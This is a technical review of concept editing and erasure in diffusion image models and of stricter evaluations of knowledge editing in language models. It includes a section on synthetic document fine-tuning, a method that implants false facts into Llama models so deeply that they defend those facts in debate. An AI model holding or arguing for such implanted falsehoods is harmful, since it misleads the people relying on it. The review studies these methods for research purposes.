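In 2023, some co-authors of the ROME and MEMIT papers applied the closed-form update to image generators again, after Bau and colleagues had first used it on GANs. By then, image generators worked from text prompts, and most were diffusion models. Yonatan Belinkov, one of these co-authors, helped design TIME, the first editor for such models. He and Bau then both worked on its successor, Unified Concept Editing.

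### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, the model in most of these experiments, a network called a U-Net removes the noise. A separate text encoder, taken from CLIP, turns the prompt into one vector *c* for each token. The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, where two matrices convert each token's vector into an attention key and an attention value:

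*k* = *W*ₖ*c* and *v* = *W*ᵥ*c*

Each patch of the unfinished picture supplies a third vector, the query. The layer compares the query with every token's key, gives more weight to tokens that match well, and passes the weighted average of the tokens' values to the patch. A patch that is turning into a flower might draw mostly on the token "roses".

These keys and values belong to attention, but each of the two matrices can also serve as a linear associative memory. The memory key is the text vector *c*, and the memory value is the matrix's output, which attention uses as a key or a value depending on the matrix. Because *c* depends only on the prompt, one change to a matrix applies at every step and in every picture.

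### Making roses blue

Stable Diffusion draws red roses when the prompt gives no colour. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed TIME to change such defaults. The user supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". In the second, the text encoder has already mixed some of the meaning of "blue" into the vector for "roses". TIME changes each matrix so that the plain vector *c* returns roughly what the blue version, *c*∗, returned before:

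minimize Σ ‖*Wc* − *W*₀*c*∗‖² + λ‖*W* − *W*₀‖²

The sum runs over the tokens the prompts share, and the second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. ROME has to find its new value by gradient descent, but TIME can take the value from the model, which can already draw blue roses. An edit takes about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits. Each came with five related prompts whose images should change and five whose images should stay the same. After an edit that makes dogs green, for example, a puppy should be green but a cat should not. They used CLIP to classify the images.

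| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Generalization | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The 22-point loss in specificity is large, but it did not show up in general measures of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. Increasing λ protects unrelated prompts better but applies the edit to fewer related ones. TIME worked best where the original model could already draw the requested result well, since the method does not teach new visual concepts.

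Interference was a problem when Orgad and colleagues tried to reduce gender stereotypes. Before editing, only 4% of the pictures for prompts about a CEO showed women. Editing that profession alone raised the share to 35.2%, but a similar edit for teachers overshot, lowering the share of women from 84.8% to 35.2%. Editing one profession also affected others. For example, an edit that made more software developers female also made more CEOs female. The researchers measured deviation from an even split on a scale where 1 means that everyone in a profession has the same gender. Across 35 professions, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when each profession was edited separately, but only to 0.48 when all were edited together.

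### Choosing what to protect

TIME's penalty resists changes equally in every direction, whether or not any important concept lies there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, edits the same cross-attention matrices and minimizes

Σ(edited) ‖*Wc* − *v*∗‖² + Σ(preserved) ‖*Wc* − *W*₀*c*‖²

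Setting the derivative to zero and solving for the change in the weights gives

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is the same formula as MEMIT's batch update, with different contents:

| | MEMIT | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| *K*₁, the keys to edit | MLP activations at each subject's last token | Text vectors at each concept's last token |
| *R*, the change in their values | Based on a search by gradient descent | Based on the model's output for another concept |
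| *C*₀, the keys to protect | Estimated from sample text | Calculated from the preserved concepts |

Replacing *C*₀ with λ times the identity matrix gives TIME. UCE also doesn't need the assumption that training left the layer at a least-squares optimum, because its target for each preserved concept is the layer's existing output.

In the small memory (3, 2) used earlier, a concept with the text vector (1, 1) has the value 5, and a neighbouring concept with the vector (1, 0) has the value 3. We want to raise the first value to 9. TIME with λ = 1 raises it to about 7.7 and changes the neighbour's value from 3 to 4.3. With the neighbour on the preserved list, UCE's formula gives the row (3, 6), which returns exactly 9 and 3. In a real model, many preserved concepts overlap with the edited ones, so the protection is only approximate.

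The new value determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, UCE maps the artist's name to "art". To suppress nudity, it maps "nudity" to an empty prompt. To balance the genders shown for a profession, it adds amounts of the vectors for "male" and "female", checks a sample of pictures, and repeats until they are balanced. It then moves the profession to the preserved list so that later edits disturb it less.

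To test erasure, Gandikota and colleagues removed ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, parachutes and French horns. On average, a classifier recognized the object in 78.2% of pictures before the edit and 2.6% afterwards. Accuracy on the other nine kinds rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, whereas a fine-tuning method, ESD-u, reduced it to 63.2%. This is an easy test of specificity, because objects such as golf balls and French horns have little in common. UCE had no list of concepts to preserve in this experiment, so the results support its basic closed-form update more than its new method of protecting other concepts.

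The list mattered more for artists, whose styles are closer to one another. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 lowered a score for how well pictures matched their captions only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and badly degraded the pictures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that another method, EMCID, scaled to more than 1,000 edits at once by adding a training stage before the closed-form update.

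For professions, the average deviation from an even gender split was 0.67 in the original model, 0.22 after editing with UCE, and 0.44 after editing with TIME. Biases associated with words other than professions remained. The original model drew men in 50% of pictures of "a person" but 88% of pictures of "a successful person".

### Where diffusion models hold a concept

Both editors change cross-attention because that is where the text influences the image, not because causal tracing identified those layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They corrupted words such as "Van Gogh" in the caption, restored each layer in turn, and measured how well the resulting image matched the original caption.

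The U-Net layers that could restore a match were spread widely and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, which carries information between parts of the picture, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, although TIME and UCE edit them successfully. As in language models, editing a layer can work even when its tracing effect is low.

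The effect was much more localized in the text encoder. For every attribute tested, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the picture. The strongest effects in GPT also occurred at that token, but in MLP layers in the middle of the network. This may be because the text encoder's first self-attention layer combines the tokens of a name, as early attention seems to do in language models.

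Basu and colleagues then built Diff-QuickFix, which edits the site with a closed-form update like TIME's. It removed styles and objects in under a second, but the same edit at any of the other 11 layers had almost no effect. This supports localization better than ROME's results did, since ROME works at most layers of GPT-J. However, TIME and UCE can change the same kinds of concept without touching the text encoder, so edits can also work outside the site.

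In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the sharp site in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in two newer models, SD-XL (which combines two text encoders) and DeepFloyd (which uses a different encoder, T5). They therefore tried another test, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a painting" instead of "Van Gogh", while the other layers receive the full prompt. If the style disappears, those layers control it.

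In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five others controlled objects. This is compatible with the tracing results because tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore an attribute, while LocoGen tests whether the attribute can appear without the contribution of a few layers.

Closed-form edits to the layers that LocoGen identified worked in every model except DeepFloyd. In DeepFloyd, the important layers also changed with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. Basu and colleagues attribute the failed edits to T5, which processes text in both directions and puts essential information on tokens after the subject. But Park and Jo found that the subject's last token was still the main site in language models that process text in both directions, so this may not fully explain the failures.

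### What else an erasure changes

Erasing a concept raises the same problem as editing a fact, because some related concepts should change and others should not. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. It compared UCE with five other methods, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

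After UCE edits, objects that should have been preserved appeared in about 67% of pictures, down from 92% before editing. That was the best result of the six methods, but much worse than in UCE's own test on ten objects. The damage was greatest for the concepts closest to the erased one. After erasing "a blue couch", for instance, none of the methods could produce a blue chair.

The erasures also missed many pictures they should have affected. All six methods suppressed "a bird" but not "a red bird". When UCE erased the word "vehicle", the model's success rate at drawing particular vehicles, such as cars, fell only from 95.7% to 94.2%. This fits the formula, which fully changes the output only for text vectors close to the edited one. "Car" and "vehicle" have different vectors, although anyone who wants to remove vehicles presumably wants to remove cars.

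A third side effect was that an erased object's attributes sometimes moved to another object. Given a prompt about a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw benches sometimes drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures before editing and in 52% after UCE edits.

Saha and colleagues removed an object more thoroughly by also erasing its variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, whereas in language models MEMIT can insert far more facts in one batch than in sequence. Saha and colleagues' comparison measured only how well the objects were removed, not the effect on the model's other abilities.

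Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that mapping every erased concept to the same generic one unnecessarily harms other concepts. Choosing a suitable replacement for each erased concept preserved unrelated concepts better.

Erased concepts have often proved recoverable, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish between removing a concept and steering the model away from it, and their results place UCE in the second group. That is plausible because UCE changes how the U-Net receives the words "Van Gogh" but not the layers that turn noise into brushstrokes, so the edit hides knowledge more than it removes it. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants roses to be blue by default, but it is crucial to someone who wants a model to be incapable of producing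 something.

### Image models built on transformers

Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer. In a U-Net's cross-attention, information flows only from the text to the picture, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. The newer models put text and picture into a single sequence and let attention run both ways. The text vectors therefore change as the picture develops, and a concept no longer has one fixed key at every layer.

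This makes the older editors less effective. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that methods designed for Stable Diffusion only partly remove a concept from FLUX, leaving a "concept residue". *GEM* (2026) likewise describes UCE as fast and simple but limited by the model's architecture.

One solution is to make the edit before the text and picture mix. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applied UCE and a new closed-form method to FLUX's embedding layers instead of its attention blocks. Both methods erased objects within seconds. In the examples for the new method, erasing cassette players had little visible effect on nine other kinds of object. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edited only the CLIP text encoder, which FLUX uses alongside T5. FLUX then generated nudity nearly 50% less often,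 and its pictures matched ordinary captions no worse than before. Some nudity remained, perhaps because the unedited T5 encoder still supplied the prompt.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks where a concept's tokens contribute most to the image through attention. They gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman", to see whether the concept disappeared. The results varied by model and concept. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12 blocks. In FLUX, famous people and copyrighted characters were easier to localize than animals.

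Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only five selected blocks of PixArt-α to remove a style. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less harm to related styles. The comparison did not include fine-tuning five randomly chosen blocks, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from selecting the right blocks.

Editing at a concept's last token also seems less well justified in these models. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that a prompt's meaning does not stay only on the tokens that express it. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how features influence one another and confirmed that generation depends mainly on the prompt in early steps and on the picture itself later.

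Researchers continue to look for particular units to edit. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) compares each unit's activity for a concept with its activity for an empty prompt, averages over repeated runs, and uses the result to decide where to erase. It applies this method to U-Nets and transformers, including FLUX.

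## Whether edited models have learned the new fact, 2025 to 2026

Most success rates for language-model editors come from tests that require an answer of only a word or two, or that check whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one. The best editors score close to 100% on these tests. Several groups have since used harder tests, in which the edited model had to write a whole answer, handle a misleading or negated prompt, or defend the new fact in an argument.

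### How the answer leaks into the test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editors on ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering tests, and picked out those that Llama 2 got wrong. They used each of six editors to correct these answers one at a time, and asked the model the same questions again. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96.8% reported in earlier studies.

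Little of this gap comes from QAEdit's questions being harder. When Yang and colleagues scored the same editors in the usual way, the editors averaged 95.6% on QAEdit across three models. With realistic scoring, they averaged 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

One cause is teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the input contains the correct answer up to that point instead of the model's own tokens. This makes training more stable, but in a test it reveals part of the answer the model is supposed to produce.

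Suppose an edit should make a model answer that BC Jean and Toby Gad wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". When the edited model writes freely, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. Under teacher forcing, the program replaces each wrong word with the correct one before the model predicts the next. The model's first word is still "Beyoncé", but once the program replaces it with "BC", the model correctly predicts "Jean". It gets the third word, "and", wrong, then predicts "Toby" and "Gad" correctly. Three of the five words match, so it scores 60%. The program also stops after five words, the length of the correct answer, so the model can't add anything false after them.

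Yang and colleagues changed the features of the test one at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 questions. The table gives success rates in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning restricted to the layers that locate-and-edit methods use.

| | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
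| Model writes without teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.9 | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The last step caused the largest drop for all three editors. Edited models often began with the right answer and then kept generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, one model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In another case, the question was about India's parliament and the target answer was Mary Kom, but the model turned her name into a sentence about boxing at the Olympics. These answers are failures for anyone using the model, but they show that the edit had made the new answer available. The realistic score therefore measures both whether a model can recall the fact and whether it can finish an answer properly.

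The editors also ranked differently on the realistic test. With Llama 2 and QAEdit, GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, scored 98.3% on the usual test but 1.2% on the realistic one, while ROME scored 95.5% and 58.5%. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* also found that the metric and batch size can change how editors rank. According to the paper, some recent datasets count an edit as successful if the expected words appear in the output, which tends to produce false positives.

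When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across all editors and models was about 9%. ROME and MEMIT produced the new answer in at most 0.2% of cases. FT-M had a success rate of 40.5%, but the models it edited kept only 0.4% to 20.4% of their old answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded. Grouping the edits into batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it made all 1,000 at once, but no batch size brought any editor's success rate on Llama 3 up to 30%.

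### Whole articles

Even a realistic test of question answering checks only a short reply. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write articles. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model is prompted to write one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. The first article should put the tower in Rome and still name the right architect. The second should not contradict the edit, and its other facts should stay the same.

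Student volunteers rated articles about only 12 edits, written by Llama 2 without the edit, by Llama 2 after a ROME edit, and by people who pretended the edit was true. The ROME-edited model's articles matched the new fact better than the unedited model's did, but scored lower on almost everything else except staying on topic. Rosati and colleagues then trained a model to imitate such ratings and used it to assess several editing methods. ROME and MEMIT often scored best on short tests, but articles from models edited with them got more of the surrounding facts wrong than articles from models edited with other methods. The long-form ratings had little or no correlation with the usual scores.

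Adding a fact the model lacked was generally easier than replacing one it already had, but keeping the added fact consistent with related information was harder. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is unclear whether an article on the Champ de Mars should still list it as a nearby landmark.

Some editors are now designed for long texts. *AnyEdit++* (2026) compares its method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit mainly by BLEU and BERTScore, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. Yang and colleagues had left BERTScore out of their tests because it tends to give high scores to false answers that are close in meaning to the right one.

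### Edits that revert

An edited model can also give the new answer to a plain question but go back to the old one when the prompt suggests it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one of their examples, ROME changes Llama 3's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president, it answers "Joe Biden" again.

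They tested three kinds of prefix: a question like that one, a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, and the old answer repeated many times, as in "Apple Apple Apple" before "Tim Cook is employed by". The table shows how often Llama 3 returned to the old answer after edits from CounterFact.

| | Question | Wikipedia summary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.4% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
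| MEMIT | 37.2% | 52.8% | 40.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 34.5% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts that had already made a model revert after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these failure rates apply to difficult cases, not to edits in general. AlphaEdit's high rates are more informative because the prompts were not selected using AlphaEdit, yet they usually made models edited with it revert too.

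A misleading prefix can also change answers that nobody has edited. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed that putting a wrong word in front of a question often made BERT and similar models give that word as the answer. To show that edited facts are unusually fragile, a test would also have to apply the same prefixes to facts the model learned in training.

Xie and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. With the prefix, the new answer built up more weakly at the subject's last token in the early layers. In later layers, certain attention heads added information about the old answer at the end of the prompt. They traced this to particular directions in the heads' output matrices, which they say encode the original knowledge. An edit to the MLP layers leaves those heads unchanged, so this fits the evidence that a model can recall a fact by more than one route. But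 every prefix contains or describes the old answer, so the heads may be partly copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights.

### Negated prompts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* claims more broadly that editing succeeds through shortcuts. Its running example is an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Locate-and-edit methods search for a change at the last token of her name that makes "English" likely. The search does not require the model to use the words between her name and the answer, such as "mother tongue" and "is". The edit might therefore only link "Darrieux" to "English", much as an adversarial attack finds a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

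A link of that kind should produce the same answer whether or not the prompt contains the word "not". To test this, the paper applied nine editors to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on four datasets, with 2,000 edits for each in batches of 100. It compared prompts ending in "is" with prompts ending in "is not". A model that has learned the new fact should not answer "English" to the negated prompt. The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama 3, where an edit counts as successful only if the output exactly matches the new answer.

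| | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The other eight editors gave similar results. On CounterFact, the rate for negated prompts was between 66.9% and 76.7% for all nine.

The last row does not fit the explanation. If the edit only linked the subject to the new answer, adding "not" should make little difference on any dataset, but on Wiki-Counterfact it almost eliminated the new answer, leaving rates of 4.2% to 8.2% across the editors. The paper says that all the editors collapse on all four datasets and that wrong answers to negated prompts were usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but in its table they were far rarer there.

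A looser score, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, gives a different result. After MEMIT edits, the new answer was still more likely than the old one for 80.3% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts. In about three-quarters of cases, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one but wrote something else. The word "not" clearly affected what the model wrote, but it seldom made the old answer more likely than the new one. The shortcut explanation may be partly right, but it is too simple if the same editor and model can behave so differently on two sets of facts.

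The paper also reports edits that used negated statements. After MEMIT edits of the form "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", Llama 3 gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt in 81.5% of CounterFact cases. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the editor's target was still the word "English" and its change applies at the last token of the name, before the model processes the "not". The result shows that these editors are a poor way to insert negative statements, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can insert positive ones.

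The paper gives no results for unedited models on negated prompts, which is the main gap in the argument. If the original Llama 3 often completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the edited fact would be failing in the same way as a fact learned in training. If the original model often answered "English", the edit would not be the cause of part of the 69.4%.

Unedited models can be expected to fail sometimes too. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT and similar models often filled in the same word whether or not a sentence was negated, completing both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are much newer and larger, so this finding does not establish how often they fail without editing. Still, a high rate of wrong answers after "is not" does not by itself show that the edit caused them.

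### Asking whether the new fact is true

The second test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* presents the new fact as a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and the edited model must reply "True" or "False". Merely being more likely to say "English" after the name would not help a model on this test.

After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of the usual prompts but accepted the new fact as true in only 37.3% of cases. Llama 3 accepted it in 64.6% of cases after MEMIT edits and 76.5% after AlphaEdit. The gap between giving the new answer and accepting it as true is large for both models, and a general difficulty with negation could not explain it. Many edits appear to change how a model completes a sentence without changing whether it judges that sentence to be true.

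The scoring makes the exact figures hard to interpret. The test leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which is reasonable because the edit had nothing to change there, but it counts a statement that went from true to false as a failure. It also doesn't include true statements from the model's training for comparison or check that the edited model now rejects the old fact, so a model that answered "True" to everything would score very well. This may have happened with Qwen2.5. After edits with a method called EMMET, the model gave the new answer to only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but called the new facts true 74.1% of the time.

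### Training on invented documents

An alternative is to surround the model with evidence for the new fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes thousands of texts that take the fact for granted, and the model then trains on them as though they were ordinary web pages. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
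2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for each kind. It wrote the documents in full and revised them.
3. They put a short tag in front of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, the trained model brought up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.
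4. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, using a small set of added weights.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting, using the most convincing of 20 system prompts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and some were false claims about earlier events. Others were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

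They measured belief depth, their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in training. They first tested generality. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. The change should also affect its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Synthetic documents and prompting both did well on such tasks, except with some of the least plausible facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly.

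Slocum and colleagues tested whether models kept a false fact when challenged, after either prompting or training on synthetic documents. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B. However, a model trained on the inverse-cube law correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, even though the model used the law to solve physics problems.

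To test internal representations, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Whether the new fact was introduced by prompting or by synthetic documents, the classifiers usually labeled it true and the old one false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated the false facts from true statements in general. They found one for most of the false facts, but not for any of those about events after the training cutoff or for three of the five about earlier events. This suggests that the model represented the most plausible falsehoods much like real knowledge.

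### Whether the comparison was fair to AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit accepts only facts with a subject, an old object and a new object, but the descriptions that Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant were several paragraphs long. So they split each description into single-sentence claims and had a language model put each claim into the required form. This conversion does not preserve causal explanations well. Several claims about one subject also produce similar keys, so their edits may partly overwrite each other.

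The two methods also received very different amounts of information. The synthetic documents described many consequences of each fact, and may have included some that were in the tests. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description generalized less well than training on varied documents, so this variety accounts for part of the advantage. AlphaEdit's settings could have mattered too, because its results vary greatly between models.

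For these reasons, the comparison probably exaggerates AlphaEdit's weakness, but the weakness is real. Some of the facts, such as the baking temperature, fit the required form. ROME and MEMIT also did badly on the consequences of edits in RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which use the kind of single fact these methods were made for. The result is best read as a comparison of two ways to implant a detailed story. Synthetic documents are clearly better at that, but they require generating tens of thousands of texts for one fact.

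### Why fine-tuning had looked weak

Editing with synthetic documents uses ordinary fine-tuning, which most editing papers had treated as a poor baseline. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already used it to match or beat specialized editors at making many edits at once. They trained the model to predict only the new answer, not the prompt, and added training examples such as paraphrases.

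In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues then examined the code behind the weak results. Most of it trained the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved on to the next and never went back. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole set of examples many times, changing the model slightly for each example on every pass.

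The order of training made a large difference. With 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3, switching from depth-first to breadth-first training raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%. For AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, the rate rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. When Yang and colleagues divided the facts into five groups, the model trained depth-first retained 51% of the first group and 96% of the last, so later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, it retained at least 97% of every group.

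Another common baseline, FT-L, scored zero with either order because it trains only on the last token of the answer. FT-M still damaged the model's general abilities after Yang and colleagues changed the order, until they also averaged each update over a batch of facts. Larger batches had made FT-M worse in the earlier QAEdit experiments, but those runs did not return to earlier facts.

They also tested where to fine-tune by training each of 160 parts of Llama 3 separately, five in every layer. Nearly all of them could learn the new facts. Early layers gave the best results on paraphrases, while later ones did less harm to general abilities. They chose one MLP matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3 and one in layer 6 of Qwen2.5. This agrees with the evidence from ROME that an edit can succeed almost anywhere, and it gives practical reasons for choosing a layer that are unrelated to where the fact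 was stored.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, batches and a single chosen location. The table compares it with two other editors after 3,000 edits to Llama 3. All scores are percentages from tests without teacher forcing. The general score is an average over five tasks.

| | zsRE: new fact | zsRE: paraphrases | zsRE: general score | CounterFact: new fact | CounterFact: other prompts |
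|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | – | 57.3 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 |

AlphaEdit did far worse on the other two models. After its edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to only 2.7% of zsRE questions. LocFT-BF also scaled much further. After it made 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of paraphrases, and its general score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

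These are by far the best results for direct recall, but the task was easier. Breadth-first training can revisit any fact repeatedly, whereas a sequential editor has to add new facts without revisiting old ones. If corrections arrive over months, LocFT-BF requires storing them all and retraining on the whole collection. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical because each edit takes less than a second and real corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one, which seems right for most uses.

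LocFT-BF generalized less well on CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the prompt. Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to only 11.8% of those prompts after editing with LocFT-BF, compared with 40.9% with MEMIT. MEMIT trains with similar added text, and Yang and colleagues report large gains when LocFT-BF does too. They did not measure specificity on neighbouring facts. Poor specificity was fine-tuning's main weakness in the original tests of ROME, which made each edit to a fresh model, so the order of training cannot explain it.

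### Tests in 2026

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison without teacher forcing and added SCR, a method that does not change the weights. SCR stores the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. It outperformed every weight-editing method they tested.

After AlphaEdit made all the edits in the zsRE test set in sequence, Llama 3.1 gave the new answer to 69.5% of the original questions and 55.5% of paraphrases, but correctly answered only 8.6% of questions that depended on the new fact indirectly, such as reverse questions. In a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning, AlphaEdit succeeded with 46% of the new facts and 7.6% of their consequences, compared with 90% and 45.3% for SCR. Edited reasoning models sometimes began with the right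 answer, then brought up the old fact while reasoning and dropped the new one. Unlike weight edits, SCR slows down every answer because it uses retrieval and longer prompts.

Ren and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit had low specificity on the reasoning model, scoring 8.0%. The unedited model scored 15.5% on the same questions, so the test leaves little room to detect damage. They caution that their results are not a reason to reject weight editing altogether.

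Their fine-tuning baselines included FT-L, the version that changing the training order could not fix, but not LocFT-BF. Other work on new editors also still reports that fine-tuning performs poorly. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) found that its performance declined sharply over 1,000 sequential edits and attributed this to overfitting. Designers of editors have also been slow to adopt the stricter tests. As late as November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's most likely output, a test that does not show what the model would write next.

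No single experiment has compared all the strongest methods. Ren and colleagues left out breadth-first fine-tuning, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* left out retrieval, and Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted one fact at a time. *MedKIT* (2026) does compare the families of methods, testing six editors, three methods of continued training and three of retrieval on medical knowledge that changes over time. For now, breadth-first fine-tuning has the best evidence for teaching a model thousands of direct answers, and synthetic documents have the best evidence for making one fact affect a wide range of behaviour. When the facts can stay outside the weights, retrieval handles questions about their consequences better than the usual editors do.

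Combining these methods may cause new problems. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made 1,000 edits by cautiously fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The model answered multiple-choice questions as well as before, but became substantially worse at judging which of several retrieved documents to trust. The usual editing tests miss this damage because they check only the model's answer, not how it chooses between conflicting sources.
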